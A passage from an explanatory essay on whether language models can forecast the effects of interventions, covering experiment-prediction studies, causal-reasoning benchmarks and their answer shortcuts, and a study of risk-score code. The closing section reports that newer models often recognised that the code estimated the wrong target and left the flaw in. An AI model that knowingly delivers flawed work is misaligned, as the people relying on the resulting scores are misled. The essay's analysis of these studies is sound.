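The most natural explanation is that the scores come from different games. An empty condition changes nothing, so a forecast with one would naturally be checked against the unedited game, while a forecast about the Republic has to be checked against the edited one. In that case, 0.360 would mean that the edited games were much harder to forecast, and the baseline forecasts could have done even worse on them. If Opus 4.5's gain was similar to those of the other nine models, its baseline forecasts would have scored about 0.39 to 0.42 on the edited games. Reversing an outcome can add at most 1 to a forecast's squared error, so the edit would have had to reverse at least a fifth of the outcomes. That is a large effect for one edit, but the effects of a small change can grow over 200 turns.

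The paper doesn't specify which game's outcomes it used, so other explanations are possible. If all three scores come from unedited games, 0.360 shows only that the condition moved Opus 4.5's forecasts far from what happened without a Republic. The forecasts should move if the Republic matters, but the score can't show whether they became accurate for games with one. If all three scores come from edited games, the condition made the forecasts far worse, with a gain of −0.19. That wouldn't contradict the results for the other nine models, but it would be strange for the condition to hurt Opus 4.5 so much when it helped Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model from the same company.

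### Effects and evidence can point the same way

A model could clearly succeed on these two edits and still confuse effects with evidence. In normal play, a civilisation has to discover the technology The Republic before it can adopt that government, so becoming a Republic is a sign of advanced science and probably of a strong economy. If the change of government also makes a civilisation richer, a model could raise its treasury forecast only because it treats the change as a sign of wealth, and still be rewarded.

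Suppose a civilisation has a 30% chance of reaching some level of wealth. Editing the save file to make it a Republic raises the chance to 50%, but among civilisations that become Republics by themselves, 65% reach it. A model that answers 50% has an expected gain of 0.040. A model that treats being a Republic as evidence and answers 65% still has an expected gain of about 0.018. The mistake would produce a negative gain if the evidence raised the probability and the intervention lowered it, or the reverse. In the AI law example, where this happens, a model that answered 61% instead of 6.4% would have a gain of about −0.30.

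Lee and colleagues distinguish the three kinds of forecast using Pearl's notation. They plan to find P(Y | X) by collecting many unedited games and counting how often events occur together. The released benchmark does not yet include these observational questions, so it does not compare models' forecasts of P(Y | X) with their forecasts of P(Y | do(X)), a comparison that would reveal any confusion between the two.

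Each forecast is currently checked against a single run of the game, so both luck and the edit affect the outcome. Lee and colleagues call the interventions a demonstration and say the test is not fully powered.

The choice of score matters too. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, the same team (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested models' forecasts of quantities in Freeciv, such as the size of a treasury. Each model gave a range of values with probabilities attached. More capable models did better at turn 90 but worse at turn 270, and the rank correlation between capability and accuracy fell from +0.67 to −0.42. The more capable models had extended past growth too far, and their highest estimates were badly wrong when the growth stopped. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models did better.

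The same pattern appeared in simulated epidemics that a public-health measure eventually brought under control. The models were given only the early growth data, with no mention of the measure, so this did not test causal forecasting. But a forecaster who overestimates how long growth would have continued without a policy will also overestimate the policy's effect.

### From survey experiments to field experiments

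Randomised experiments provide much more evidence, and that evidence is about real people. In the best-known early study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate responses to 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and about 105,000 participants. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ones, equalling or beating the accuracy of human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have memorised, the correlation was 0.90.

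*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found something similar for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

Correlation, however, doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. A forecaster who tripled every effect would still have a correlation of 1, but would badly mislead anyone deciding whether a policy was worth its cost. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, point out that GPT-4's raw predictions in the study by Hewitt and colleagues systematically overestimated the effects, so its errors were large compared with those of human forecasters.

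Field experiments are closer to what a policymaker needs than survey experiments, because they measure what people do in ordinary life, while survey experiments mostly measure what people say after reading something. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) extracted 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers in leading economics journals. One example is "receiving housing vouchers reduces quarterly employment rates". A GPT model read a description of each experiment and chose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship, and it was right 78% of the time.

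This result is weaker than it looks. Random guessing among three options would be right a third of the time, but a model that had learned that published conclusions are seldom "no relationship" could rule out that option and be right about half the time. Many of the papers, which date from 2000 to 2024, were probably also in the model's training data. Chen and colleagues removed numbers from the conclusions, so the test covers only the direction of an effect. The model was almost always right on 71% of the conclusions and almost never on 18%. It was least accurate on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

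### Forecasting results before publication

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the strongest evidence. It tests forecasts of the size of effects as well as their direction, and guards much more carefully against memorisation. Economists often register an experiment's plan before they have results. Vivalt gathered registrations whose results first became public in 2026, had AI models turn the plans into precise questions, and matched the questions with the published results. After screening, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. The forecasting models saw the plans but had no search tools, and Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its reported cut-off date.

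Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD) to compare studies of wages, test scores and purchases. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens half the time, 0.1 SD is 5 percentage points. On the 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 SD and an average error of 0.098 SD. The table shows mean squared errors for these papers. The last column subtracts the part of the error due to sampling noise in the experiments, and covers only the 19 papers that gave enough information to do this.

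| Forecast | Mean squared error | With sampling noise removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Forecasting no effect is a useful baseline because many interventions do very little. GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 47% lower than this baseline's, or 62% lower with sampling noise removed. The models also got the scale of the effects roughly right. When GPT-6 Astra forecast one effect to be 0.10 SD larger than another, the actual difference averaged about 0.09 SD. For five of the six models tested, the 80% ranges contained the result 75% to 83% of the time, so the ranges were about as wide as they should have been.

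The models might still have seen the results, so Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news stories, and excluded papers that had any. Vivalt also had the models flag any results they remembered. They flagged none in the final sample but did flag some in the excluded papers, which suggests that the check works at least some of the time. Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had forecast most accurately, since those would be the most likely to have leaked. The models still beat the average of the remaining papers with up to half the papers removed.

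The 862 questions come from only 21 papers, and a few papers account for much of the error. Fewer than half of the questions the AI models originally wrote could be matched with published results. Well-documented studies may also be the easiest to forecast, as Vivalt acknowledges. No human forecasters answered the same questions. Still, the results are good evidence that current models can predict a lot about the effects of interventions.

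### Simulated people are a poor substitute

Researchers can also get a forecast by having a model play each participant and then comparing the simulated groups. This has worked much less well in recent field trials, although those studies used older or smaller models than Vivalt did.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) used two trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination. One offered cash or a health message in rural Ghanaian villages, and the other tested a payment of 200 kronor and four other treatments in Sweden. Official records showed who got vaccinated. The researchers used GPT-4o and four open models, two from OLMo 2 and two from Qwen3. They also trained the open models on related trials and surveys, on a pilot sample from the trial itself, or on both.

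Without the pilot, the simulated effects were erratic. After training on related trials, the four open models estimated that the Swedish payment changed vaccination by +45, +20, +8 and −5 percentage points, while the actual effect among the participants kept for testing was +4.7. The method magnifies errors because it calculates each effect as the difference between two vaccination rates, and some of the untrained models' rates were wrong by as much as 75 points.

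Training on the pilot made the simulated vaccination rates realistic, but the models were mostly copying the pilot, including its random errors. In Sweden, models trained only on the pilot had a typical error of 2.3 to 3.0 points in their forecasts of the effects, compared with 2.3 points for forecasting no effect and 1.7 for reusing the pilot's own estimates. There was no sign that the models had learned anything useful about the effects, but the trials were too noisy to rule it out, since chance alone could produce errors of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana.

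GPT-4o's apparent success on the Swedish trial may have come from memorization. It put the effect of the payment at 4.2 points, which matches the published estimate for the whole trial, not the 4.7 points among the participants used for testing. However, OLMo 2 failed to reproduce the trial's results even though the trial was definitely in its training data, so models don't always reproduce results they were trained on.

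A model can simulate people's answers realistically and still misjudge the effect of an intervention. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small models simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment on climate beliefs and behaviour. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, but they missed the true effects by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Showing the models examples of similar people's answers made the simulated answers more realistic but usually made the effect estimates less accurate. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on climate-friendly behaviour rose from 8 points to 44.

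The models erred partly because they tied behaviour too closely to belief. The correlation between the two was 0.11 among the human participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's simulated answers. A message that changes what people believe may barely change what they do, so a simulation that exaggerates the link will overstate the message's effect on behaviour.

Models can also underestimate an effect. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) had GPT-4o mini predict click rates for headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers. Headlines phrased as questions had a click rate 0.116 percentage points lower than the alternatives. The model predicted a drop of 0.045 points, which is the right direction but less than half the size.

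### What random assignment tells the model

A model could achieve Vivalt's impressive results without being able to tell effects from evidence, because in a randomised experiment P(Y | X) is the same as the probability of Y if X is imposed. Suppose a coin flip decided whether the AI law passed. A shock would be just as common with the law as without it, at 2%, so P(s | X) would equal P(s) and the two formulas from the earlier example would both give 6.4%. A model that answered every causal question with P(Y | X) would score just as well, as long as it knew about the coin flip.

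A registered plan describes the treatment, the comparison group and how people will be assigned. One of Vivalt's questions is even worded as the effect on the probability that "a randomized visitor" makes a purchase. The model doesn't have to infer why some people got the treatment, or recognize that the reason could matter. A minister who asks about a new law doesn't provide a description like this.

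Gui and Toubia show what can happen when the description is missing. They asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and consider 40 supermarket products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price. The researchers set the prices but didn't tell the model that. When they asked it to fill in other details, it inferred from a high price that the shopper had paid more last time and that competing products also cost more. Those inferences would be reasonable if the shopper had come across the price in a shop, but not when an experimenter set it, because that can't change what the shopper paid last time.

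The simulated purchases were wrong as well. As the price rose, the model's shoppers became more likely to buy at first and then less likely. In a survey that showed 991 Americans randomly chosen prices, people became less likely to buy as the price rose.

Gui and Toubia then told a range of GPT models that the price was random. The error fell for every model, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the purchase probability fell from 53 percentage points to 40. The new prompt also gave the range of possible prices and told the model to act as an expert predicting customers' behaviour instead of as a customer. These other changes may explain part of the improvement.

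Only two of the 39 papers that Vivalt began with studied a change that nobody had randomised. One was about school phone bans, and the other was about bans on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. These are the closest to a minister's question, but two papers are too few to show whether models can forecast such effects. Even for these two, the researchers explained in their registrations that they would isolate the effect by comparing how outcomes changed in places with and without the policy.

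## What do causal-reasoning tests show about interventions and counterfactuals?

Randomised experiments can't show whether a model distinguishes an action's effect on an outcome from the evidence the action gives about that outcome, because the two are the same when treatment is assigned at random. Written tests can show this, because the test writer specifies the causes in an invented scenario and can give the action and the outcome a common cause. The correct answer can then be calculated without waiting for an event or running an experiment.

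### From a causal diagram to a correct answer

The best-known test of this kind is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes how it works. A program takes a causal diagram with yes-or-no variables, assigns probabilities to it and picks a question from one of Pearl's three levels. It then computes the yes-or-no answer and uses a template to turn everything into English.

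Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, reprint a question about patients and a drug. It gives the model four probabilities:

| | Not assigned the drug | Assigned the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Has a sister | 48% | 8% |
| Has low cholesterol | 71% | 76% |

The model must say whether having a sister will increase the chance of low cholesterol. The story is absurd, but some of CLadder's questions defy common sense on purpose, so that a model has to follow the diagram. A full CLadder question also describes the diagram in words. The variables here fit this one:

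```
                    unobserved factor
                      /           \
                     v             v
drug assignment --> sister --> low cholesterol
```

The unobserved factor is a confounder. We can't adjust for it as we did for the shock in the AI law example, because nobody knows its value. But nothing in the diagram affects the drug assignment, so the confounder is equally common in both columns of the table. The assignment can also affect cholesterol only through sisters. The 5-point rise in low cholesterol must therefore come from the 40-point fall in sisters:

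(76 − 71) / (8 − 48) = −0.125

If having a sister has the same effect on everyone, it lowers the chance of low cholesterol by 12.5 percentage points. The correct answer is no, but a model that only compared 76% with 71% would answer yes.

Yu and Zhou report that GPT-4 got 62% of CLadder's questions right in 2023, where guessing would get about 50%. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 94.7% of them right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.5%. Taken at face value, these scores mean the models have nearly mastered formal causal reasoning.

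### The step that earlier tests left out

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests of counterfactual reasoning skip an essential part of it, inferring unstated facts from what happened. In one of their word problems, Ravi orders 6 catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount, and pays a fee per tray that the problem doesn't state. The total is $353.88. To work out what 11 trays would have cost, a model must first infer the fee from that total.

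The solution has three steps:

1. Infer the hidden state from what happened. Six discounted trays cost $350.88, so the fees came to $3, or 50 cents per tray.
2. Change one thing. Ravi now orders 11 trays, while the price, discount and fee stay the same.
3. Run the situation forward. Eleven discounted trays cost $643.28 and the fees are $5.50, so the total is $648.78.

If the problem states the 50-cent fee, the first step is unnecessary, because anyone can price 11 trays without looking at Ravi's original bill. The problem is then about an intervention, even though it still says "if instead". Vashishtha and colleagues find that many earlier tests have this flaw because they give the model complete information. In one, GPT-4 had to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, which is unfamiliar but involves nothing hidden to infer. Many of these tests were meant to measure how robust models are,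 not to study counterfactuals in Pearl's sense.

Most of Vashishtha and colleagues' own test uses short Python functions. The model sees the code, one input and its output, but not the value of a hidden variable that also affects the output. It must work out what a different input would have produced. Several hidden values may fit the original output, so a question can have several correct answers. The table shows how often models gave all the correct answers and no others.

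| Model | Short if-else code | Longer if-else code | While loops | Three hidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76% | 90% | 74% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | 55% | 73% | 59% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 59% | 47% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 33% | 4% | 42% |

In a paired version, the model also sees the hidden value, which turns the question into one about an intervention. Vashishtha and colleagues write that two reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, were nearly perfect on this version but scored less than half on the counterfactual one. Their results support "less than half" only for functions with three hidden variables. On the other sets, o4-mini's score dropped clearly but less sharply, to between 74% and 90%.

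Some of the drop probably comes from the extra computation. Running code forwards with known values is easy, but a model working backwards has to find every hidden value that could have produced the output, and gets no credit if it misses one. The word problems are a fairer comparison because finding Ravi's fee takes only simple arithmetic. GPT-4o still fell from 93% on the intervention version to 69% on the counterfactual one, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 95% to 82%.

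The models' written reasoning also suggests that they struggled with the first step. Some assumed a value for the hidden variable because the problem would otherwise have been too complex. Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini grade the reasoning of several Qwen models, and it rated the larger ones better at calculating but not at following the three steps.

### Training a model to infer the hidden state

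Vashishtha and colleagues then tried to teach the three steps to small Qwen models, using only code with if-else branches. In one experiment, the models learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. In the other, they learned by reinforcement: they attempted problems and got a reward only when the final answer was exactly right. These are the results for the largest of them, with 7 billion parameters:

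| Training | Short if-else code | Longer if-else code | While loops | Three hidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 28% | 3% | 18% |
| Imitation | 59% | 42% | 2% | 23% |
| Reinforcement | 68% | 58% | 8% | 36% |

Imitation and reinforcement both worked on problems like those in training. Only reinforcement helped on every unfamiliar kind of code, and it also helped on the word problems, where imitation failed. On loops and on functions with three hidden variables, the 7-billion-parameter model became about as good as a Qwen model ten times its size that had not had this training. It still got 92% of the loops wrong, often because it followed the right steps but miscalculated.

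So training can teach a model to infer a hidden state, and the skill carries over from code to everyday arithmetic. These experiments don't show that the model can distinguish problems that require this skill from those that don't, because every training problem required it.

### Questions with no answer key

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces WhatIfBench, which covers the kind of "what if" questions that people ask about history and policy. These are very different from questions about code and catering bills. The benchmark has 220 open-ended questions adapted from sources such as the website *xkcd What If*, Quora and a forum for alternate history. One example is what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Nobody knows the correct answer, so Wang and colleagues score the explanation instead.

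GPT-5.4 gives each answer two scores. For the process score, it breaks the answer into claims, lists the causal links between them and checks whether the answer's text supports each link. The score is the percentage of links that pass. For the rubric score, it rates the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria specific to the question, such as whether it covers the main mechanisms and acknowledges uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two, on a scale of 0 to 100.

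GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models at 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1. The other four scored between 52 and 56. Opus 4.7 was close to GPT-5.5 on process (63.4 against 65.9) but further behind on the rubric (54.8 against 63.3). Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault was a gap in the causal chain, which affected 49% of GPT-5.5's and 61% of Opus 4.7's. Opus 4.7 also strayed from the premise in 30% of its weak answers, about twice as often as GPT-5.5.

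The marking is fairly reliable. Its scores correlated at 0.83 with human ratings, compared with 0.94 between human raters, and the six models kept the same ranking when Claude Sonnet 5 did the marking. An answer that merely restated the question got about 6 points. But a high score doesn't mean the predicted consequences are right. A false causal link can pass the process check if the answer states it clearly. The benchmark may also mostly measure general ability, since the six models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a general index of AI capability.

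One of the rubrics rewards an account of how a policy came about, which a policymaker may not want. The question is what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. A model took the policy as given and traced its effects on the war, the public and the women's movement. It got 3 out of 10 on the first criterion because it hadn't described an earlier change in society that would have made the policy possible. That criterion is reasonable for alternate history. But an intervention overrides an action's usual causes, so someone who asks what a policy would do needs to know its effects, not what led to it. In the AI law example, the earlier change is the shock, and including it raises the figure from 6.4% to 61%.

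### Do models need familiar names?

A model that knows smoking causes cancer can answer many questions about smoking without using the diagram. To test this, Yu and Zhou replaced the names in CLadder questions with labels such as X1 and X2 and kept the numbers the same. On intervention questions, average accuracy fell 7.6 points, from 61.8% to 54.2%, for five small models (4 to 14 billion parameters) and 6.7 points, from 64.2% to 57.5%, for nine larger open models (70 billion to about a trillion parameters). Among the small models, the drop was especially large on topics where a model would have strong prior beliefs, such as vaccines (21 points).

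Some of these drops may come from damaged questions. Yu and Zhou print three examples, and in two of them the relabelling breaks the link between the facts and the question. In one, the facts are still about people who "drink coffee", but the question asks about "X2 coffee", because the program replaced "drinking" and not "drink". Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some phrases became ungrammatical, but argue that this can't be the main cause, partly because the drop disappears on CLadder questions that already use made-up words. But the models already scored close to chance on those questions, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

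The larger models lost far more on two tests of everyday causal reasoning, an average of 30 points on one and 18 on the other. Those tests supply no diagram or probabilities, and Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in them with placeholders such as X1 and X2. Even a perfect causal reasoner would struggle to say what X1 does to X2 without knowing what they stand for.

Most of these models also had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. For newer reasoning models, the names hardly seem to matter. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 correctly answered 94.1% of the original CLadder questions that used made-up words and 95.2% of those that contradicted common sense.

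Results from other tests are mixed. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored at least 90% when the story agreed with what they already knew, but those questions may require little more than recall. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tests models on policy evaluation. On its harder questions, where guessing would be right a third of the time, models averaged 68% when the true result was obvious and 69% when it was counter-intuitive. However, GPT-4.1 scored only 43% on the counter-intuitive questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.5% on them, compared with 64.8% for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

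### Right answers without the diagram

A more serious problem than familiar names is that CLadder's program leaves patterns in the questions that give away many of the answers, as Clarke and colleagues found. Many questions about a treatment's effect state how common the outcome is without and with the treatment, then ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. A model can answer nearly all the treatment-effect questions correctly by comparing the first two numbers, even though some questions give seven.

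This is a severe flaw for testing whether models confuse effects with evidence. The two numbers in questions of that form are P(Y | not X) and P(Y | X). A model that always read actions as evidence would get a high score by comparing them. The question about sisters is one of the exceptions.

Clarke and colleagues tested how well a model could do using such patterns alone. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features such as a question's length, its first two probabilities and whether it contained the word "increase". The classifier had no description of the causal diagram, but it answered 86.8% of the questions correctly.

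Clarke and colleagues think the strongest models probably learned the same patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. When they deleted the diagram and background from the questions, five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points of accuracy. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, which made the answers impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Trivial changes sometimes had a larger effect. GPT-5.2 always got one question right until the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working", and then almost always got it wrong.

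This shows that a high CLadder score is weak evidence of causal reasoning, but not that the models lack it. A good reasoner who had lost the diagram would also fall back on comparing the two numbers. And Clarke and colleagues' own results by question type don't fit the shortcut explanation very well:

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
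| Average effect of a treatment | 97% | 99.6% | 99% |
| Two separate causes of one effect | 100% | 94.5% | 70% |
| Adjusting for a confounder | 62% | 92% | 92% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 49% | 94% | 93% |
| All ten types | 87% | 95% | 93.5% |

The second row covers questions in which two unrelated things both cause a third, and the model has to say whether one of the two affects the other. The answer is always no, so a model can get it from the wording alone. If GPT-5.6 Sol had learned CLadder's patterns, these should have been its easiest questions, but it got 30% of them wrong. On counterfactuals with fixed rules, the random forest did no better than guessing, while both GPT models got more than 90% right. They must have used something that the random forest's features don't capture, plausibly actual reasoning, especially since GPT-5.5 got only 70% of these right with reasoning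 switched off.

The questions about confounders are the closest to the AI law example, and the two GPT models did well on them. But the set had only 74 of these questions, so the models' true accuracy could easily be several points higher or lower.

### Why GPT-5.5 scored both 50% and 84% on the same benchmark

Clarke and colleagues' most striking result comes from another benchmark, which uses made-up events and simple rules. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives this example. Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. The absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, which causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. Does Wrox still happen without Nuv and Splee? Yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox.

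The benchmark has 1,200 questions, and the answer is yes for half of them. In Clarke and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. The random forest scored 79.1%, although it was trained only on CLadder. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that models' skill on CLadder doesn't carry over to similar problems.

Other researchers got very different scores from the same models:

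| Model | Prompt or setting | Tested by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain question | Chen and colleagues | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | Write out the diagram and the type of question first | Chen and colleagues | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | Worked examples, fixed steps and a final check | Chen and colleagues | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o | One-word prompt | Clarke and colleagues | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | One-word prompt, no reasoning | Clarke and colleagues | 51.9% |
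| GPT-5.5 | One-word prompt, medium reasoning | Clarke and colleagues | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Comparison with WhatIfBench | Wang and colleagues | 83.6% |

Wang and colleagues also measured scores of 80.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and at least 76% for each of the other four models they tested. Unless GPT-5.5 used shortcuts, its 84% on CounterBench means it can follow the test's rules most of the time. The near-chance scores are therefore probably due largely to how Clarke and colleagues ran the test.

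The prompt is an obvious possible explanation for low accuracy. A model that has to reply with one word can't write out the chain of events, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 37 points when Chen and colleagues made it write out the chain step by step. On four of the benchmark's five question types, some older models in their tests gave the same answer every time, which guarantees a score of exactly 50% on those types. Random guessing also scores about 50%, so accuracy alone can't show which of the two a model was doing.

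But the one-word prompt can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5.5 did no better with medium reasoning, which should let it work through the chain before replying. On CLadder, the same setting raised its accuracy from 81% to 95%. Perhaps the request for a one-word answer led the model to reason very little.

GPT-5.5 may also have interpreted the rules differently. In ordinary English, "Nuv causes Druk" doesn't imply that Druk never happens without Nuv, but CounterBench's answers depend on that implication. The questions do include a statement that there are no unmentioned causes, but the reader has to work out what this implies. Two PhD students got 97.75% of a sample right after practice examples, detailed guidelines and a discussion of the standards. The prompt that raised GPT-4o to 89.4% also includes worked examples. Models given only the question had no such help. Clarke and colleagues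 could test this explanation by stating the convention in the prompt and running GPT-5.5 again.

Errors in the answer key are an unlikely explanation, because the random forest could hardly have reached 79.1% by chance. Its success suggests that CounterBench contains its own clues to the answers. One may be the word "or", which is among the classifier's features. If every event needs all of its causes, removing the first event always prevents the last one, so a "yes" usually requires an "or" or a "not" somewhere in the rules. The random forest could use this pattern without following any chain of events.

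### When nobody supplies the diagram

CLadder gives the model a causal diagram and the probabilities. A minister who asks about a pause on AI training provides neither, so the forecaster has to decide what causes what and how strongly. Of the tests here, only WhatIfBench requires anything similar, and its results can't be checked against real outcomes.

The ability to calculate does carry over. If a prompt contained the diagram and numbers from the AI law example, GPT-5.5 with reasoning would probably work out that the law reduces the risk. Newer models should too, although there appear to be no published scores on these tests for any model more recent than GPT-5.6 Sol. Bad arithmetic is therefore unlikely to cause bad advice from current models if they can reason before answering. A forecasting prompt that demands only a probability might prevent that reasoning.

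In FutureSearch's pause question, Opus 5 identified the shock for itself and then answered the conditional question it was asked, so a missing diagram wasn't the problem there either. Even a perfect score by the same model on a CLadder-style test would not have warned the policymaker.

A forecaster has to know when to skip the first step of Ravi's problem, inferring the hidden state. The bond trader who hears that the pause has passed should infer a shock, but the minister who asks what imposing the pause would do needs a forecast without that inference. A model trained only on problems like Ravi's, where the inference is always right, has had no training in telling these cases apart.

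## Do models notice which causal question they have been asked?

A model can correctly calculate an action's effect when explicitly asked to on a test, yet answer a different question when someone describes a problem in ordinary words. An analyst who wants a risk score, or a manager who wants a proposal for the board, may not mention causes. Three studies from 2026 use tasks that are closer to such requests than the written causal tests are.

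### Families that look safe because they got help

Workers on a county's child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate, and the county refers the families it investigates to services such as counselling and home visits. To decide well, a worker needs to know how likely a new report is if the county does *not* investigate. The county's records can be misleading because the county has already helped many of the families at highest risk.

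The numbers below are made up, with equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk families. Their averages roughly match the synthetic records that Zhang and Coston (2026) created for *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*

| | Share the county investigated | New report if investigated | New report if not | New report in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk families | 90% | 10% | 40% | 13% |
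| Low-risk families | 10% | 10% | 20% | 19% |

For high-risk families, the recorded rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. These families look safer than low-risk families only because most of them got help. If the county used these rates to choose whom to investigate, it would leave the high-risk families alone, and their rate of new reports would rise from 13% to 40%.

Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes, a notation that Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923 for randomised experiments and Donald Rubin later extended to other data. Let T be 1 if the county investigates a family and 0 if it doesn't. Y(1) is what would happen to the family with an investigation, and Y(0) is what would happen without one. The recorded outcome, Y, is whichever of the two happened. X stands for the facts known about the family beforehand, not for the action. The worker needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome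 without an investigation for families with those facts, which Pearl would write using do(T = 0). A model fitted to all the records estimates E[Y | X] instead.

E[Y | X] averages over whatever the county would have decided anyway. If a model gives this number when the worker needs a forecast for a particular decision, its mistake is closer to ignoring the condition. The forecast leaves the decision out, so the model isn't reading an action as evidence.

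One remedy is to use only the families that the county didn't investigate:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

In the example, this gives the correct 40% and 20%. It assumes that, among families with the same recorded facts, the county's decision is unrelated to what would happen without help, and that the county sometimes leaves each kind of family alone. If workers also acted on something missing from the records, such as a caller's tone, the high-risk families they left alone would probably be the safer ones, so the estimate for high-risk families would be too low.

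### What models do without a hint

Zhang and Coston asked eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for risk scores like this one, making 30 separate requests for each prompt. Besides the child welfare score, they asked for two others. One predicted patients' healthcare costs, to help choose whom to enrol in a programme of extra care. The other predicted jobseekers' earnings, to help choose whom to enrol in job training. For all three, the right target was the outcome without the programme.

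The basic prompt included descriptions of the data columns, ten sample rows and the score's purpose. In child welfare, it also included the fact that investigated families were referred to services, but not that these services made the recorded outcomes a poor guide. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each piece of code used a valid method for the right target. A human also checked a main sample of code from newer models and agreed with Claude in 104 of 105 cases.

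| Code with the right target, no hint | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models | 23% | 2% | 78% |

The newer models differed greatly. In child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right target in 24 of 30 responses, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 and GPT-6 Sol in 3. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. In employment, GPT-6 Astra chose it in 3 of 30 responses, and each of the other four did in at least 26.

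The mistake matters least in healthcare. Only 0.9% of those patients were in the programme, so for most kinds of patient the recorded costs are close to what they would have been without it. For the same reason, the unconditional forecast in the AI law example was almost the same as the forecast without the law. But this can't explain why the models did so much better in employment, where about 10% of people had the training, than in child welfare, where the county investigated about half the families.

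Zhang and Coston suspect that familiarity explains it. The employment data come from a well-known study of job training, which researchers often use to teach and test causal methods. But familiarity with a dataset isn't enough. Across all prompts, 26% of the newer models' healthcare responses named the data's original source or related work, despite efforts to disguise it. That dataset is famous for a different flaw, which is that the cost of care is a poor measure of how ill a patient is. The models may be recalling the lesson usually taught with a dataset instead of working out what the decision requires.

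### Saying it and not doing it

The newer models often recognised the problem but left it in the code. They did this in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. GPT-6 Astra was the most extreme case, explaining the problem in 28 of 30 child-welfare responses and fixing it in none.

These responses have a reasonable defence. In the child-welfare prompt, the user asked for "a predictive model for re_referred", the column of recorded outcomes, so a model that predicted that column did what the user literally asked. Of the 86 child-welfare responses that recognised the problem without fixing it, 63 also warned that the score didn't estimate what the risk would be without an investigation. Opus 5 did something similar when it gave FutureSearch a conditional forecast of the pause and explained the shock behind it.

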